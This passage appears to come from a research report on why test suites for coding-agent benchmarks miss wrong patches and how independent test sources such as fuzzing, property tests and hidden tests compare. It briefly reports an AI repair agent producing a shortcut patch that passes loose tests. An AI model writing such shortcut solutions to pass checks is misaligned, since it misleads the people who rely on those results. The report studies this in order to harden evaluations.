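Current repair projects rely heavily on single models. In the experiment on eight tasks, Rajan used Claude models for the attacks, the new tests and the judging. Liu and colleagues used the same Qwen model to find loose suites and to repair them, and the model they trained was also a Qwen model. In the doccmd task, the repair agent produced the same kind of shortcut as the wrong patch from the audit, which it had not seen. One example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the model tending to produce the same errors each time.

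This similarity between models can also be useful. On HumanEval, tests chosen because they caught other models' wrong programs also caught most of GPT-4's wrong programs. A model that makes the same mistakes as the one in training may be good at guessing which wrong patches to test for. The risk is that its tests will miss mistakes that neither model recognises as mistakes.

Having the same model write more tests is not a reliable way to strengthen a test suite. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) covers more than 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Suites with more tests were only slightly more likely to catch the bug. Code coverage was somewhat useful for comparing models when they wrote tests from correct code, but unreliable when the code they saw might contain the bug.

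### Sources that might fail differently

Tests from other sources may catch what one model misses. The table shows how five of them might deal with the doccmd shortcut. Fuzzing means running a program on many random or altered inputs. A property-based test states a general rule and checks it on many generated inputs.

| Source of tests | How it might catch the shortcut | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
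| Fuzzing against the gold patch | Run both patches on random folders and settings, and compare the results | It flags harmless differences and misses errors that the gold patch shares |
| Property-based tests | Check that doccmd always processes exactly the files with the chosen extensions | Someone has to think of the rule |
| Comparing independent solutions | Look for settings on which separately written patches disagree | The solutions may all contain the same mistake |
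| Specialists | A regular user of doccmd may think of custom extensions | Their time is expensive, and they have testing habits too |
| Hidden tests by another author | Someone who has read the issue but not the fix writes the tests | If the issue is vague, the tests may be unfair or incomplete |

Fuzzing has worked well on code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which randomly generated tests improved the automatic assessment of patches by 190% over earlier methods. Fuzzing doesn't need a language model to choose the inputs, which removes one source of shared gaps, but judging the outputs still depends on the gold patch.

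Comparing solutions by different models may miss faults that the models share. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, and comparing the two programs in such a pair might reveal nothing. A person working from the instructions alone, like the second engineer in the V2 project, may be a better source of independent solutions.

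Closing some gaps requires specialist knowledge. One of the scientific tasks that Rajan audited is to produce a map of magnetic susceptibility, and its checking program accepts a map in which every value is 34% too high. Tightening the limit requires knowing how far a sound method may underestimate the true values.

The best evidence for using tests by another author is still Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that models catch more faults when they write tests from the description without seeing the faulty code. Ray found that hidden tests rejected all 16 wrong programs that a checker with only visible tests had accepted. Those programs were simple and built to show known weaknesses, so the result is little evidence of whether hidden tests catch errors that nobody anticipated.

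Two projects report enough data to show whether different methods find different problems. In the V2 project, the audit of the task files flagged 161 of the 731 tasks, and the audit of failed attempts flagged 54. Dan and colleagues report that 39 of the 54 were new, so both audits flagged the other 15. If the audits were independent, the expected overlap would be about 12 tasks (161 × 54 / 731). The two methods were therefore nearly independent, and using both was worthwhile. However, the audits covered defects of any kind, and weak tests were the main fault in few of the flagged tasks.

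The other comparison comes from the scientific tasks for which Rajan submitted damaged outputs. These outputs exposed loose checking programs in five tasks, and direct attacks had not succeeded on any of the five. This is weak evidence of independence because direct attacks had succeeded on only one scientific task.

Both comparisons concern ways of finding flaws. Comparing test writers would show whether two sources miss the same errors. Yu and colleagues may already have the material to do this, since GPT-5 and GLM-4.7 each strengthened tests for the same 50 tasks. Running both sets of tests on the same wrong patches would show how many of the patches pass both.

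If two sources of tests miss different errors, developers should use both on every task. If they divided the tasks between the sources, the errors each source misses would go uncaught in its share. However, using both can leave more tasks with overly strict tests. If each source independently wrote an overly strict test for 10% of tasks, 19% of tasks would have at least one.
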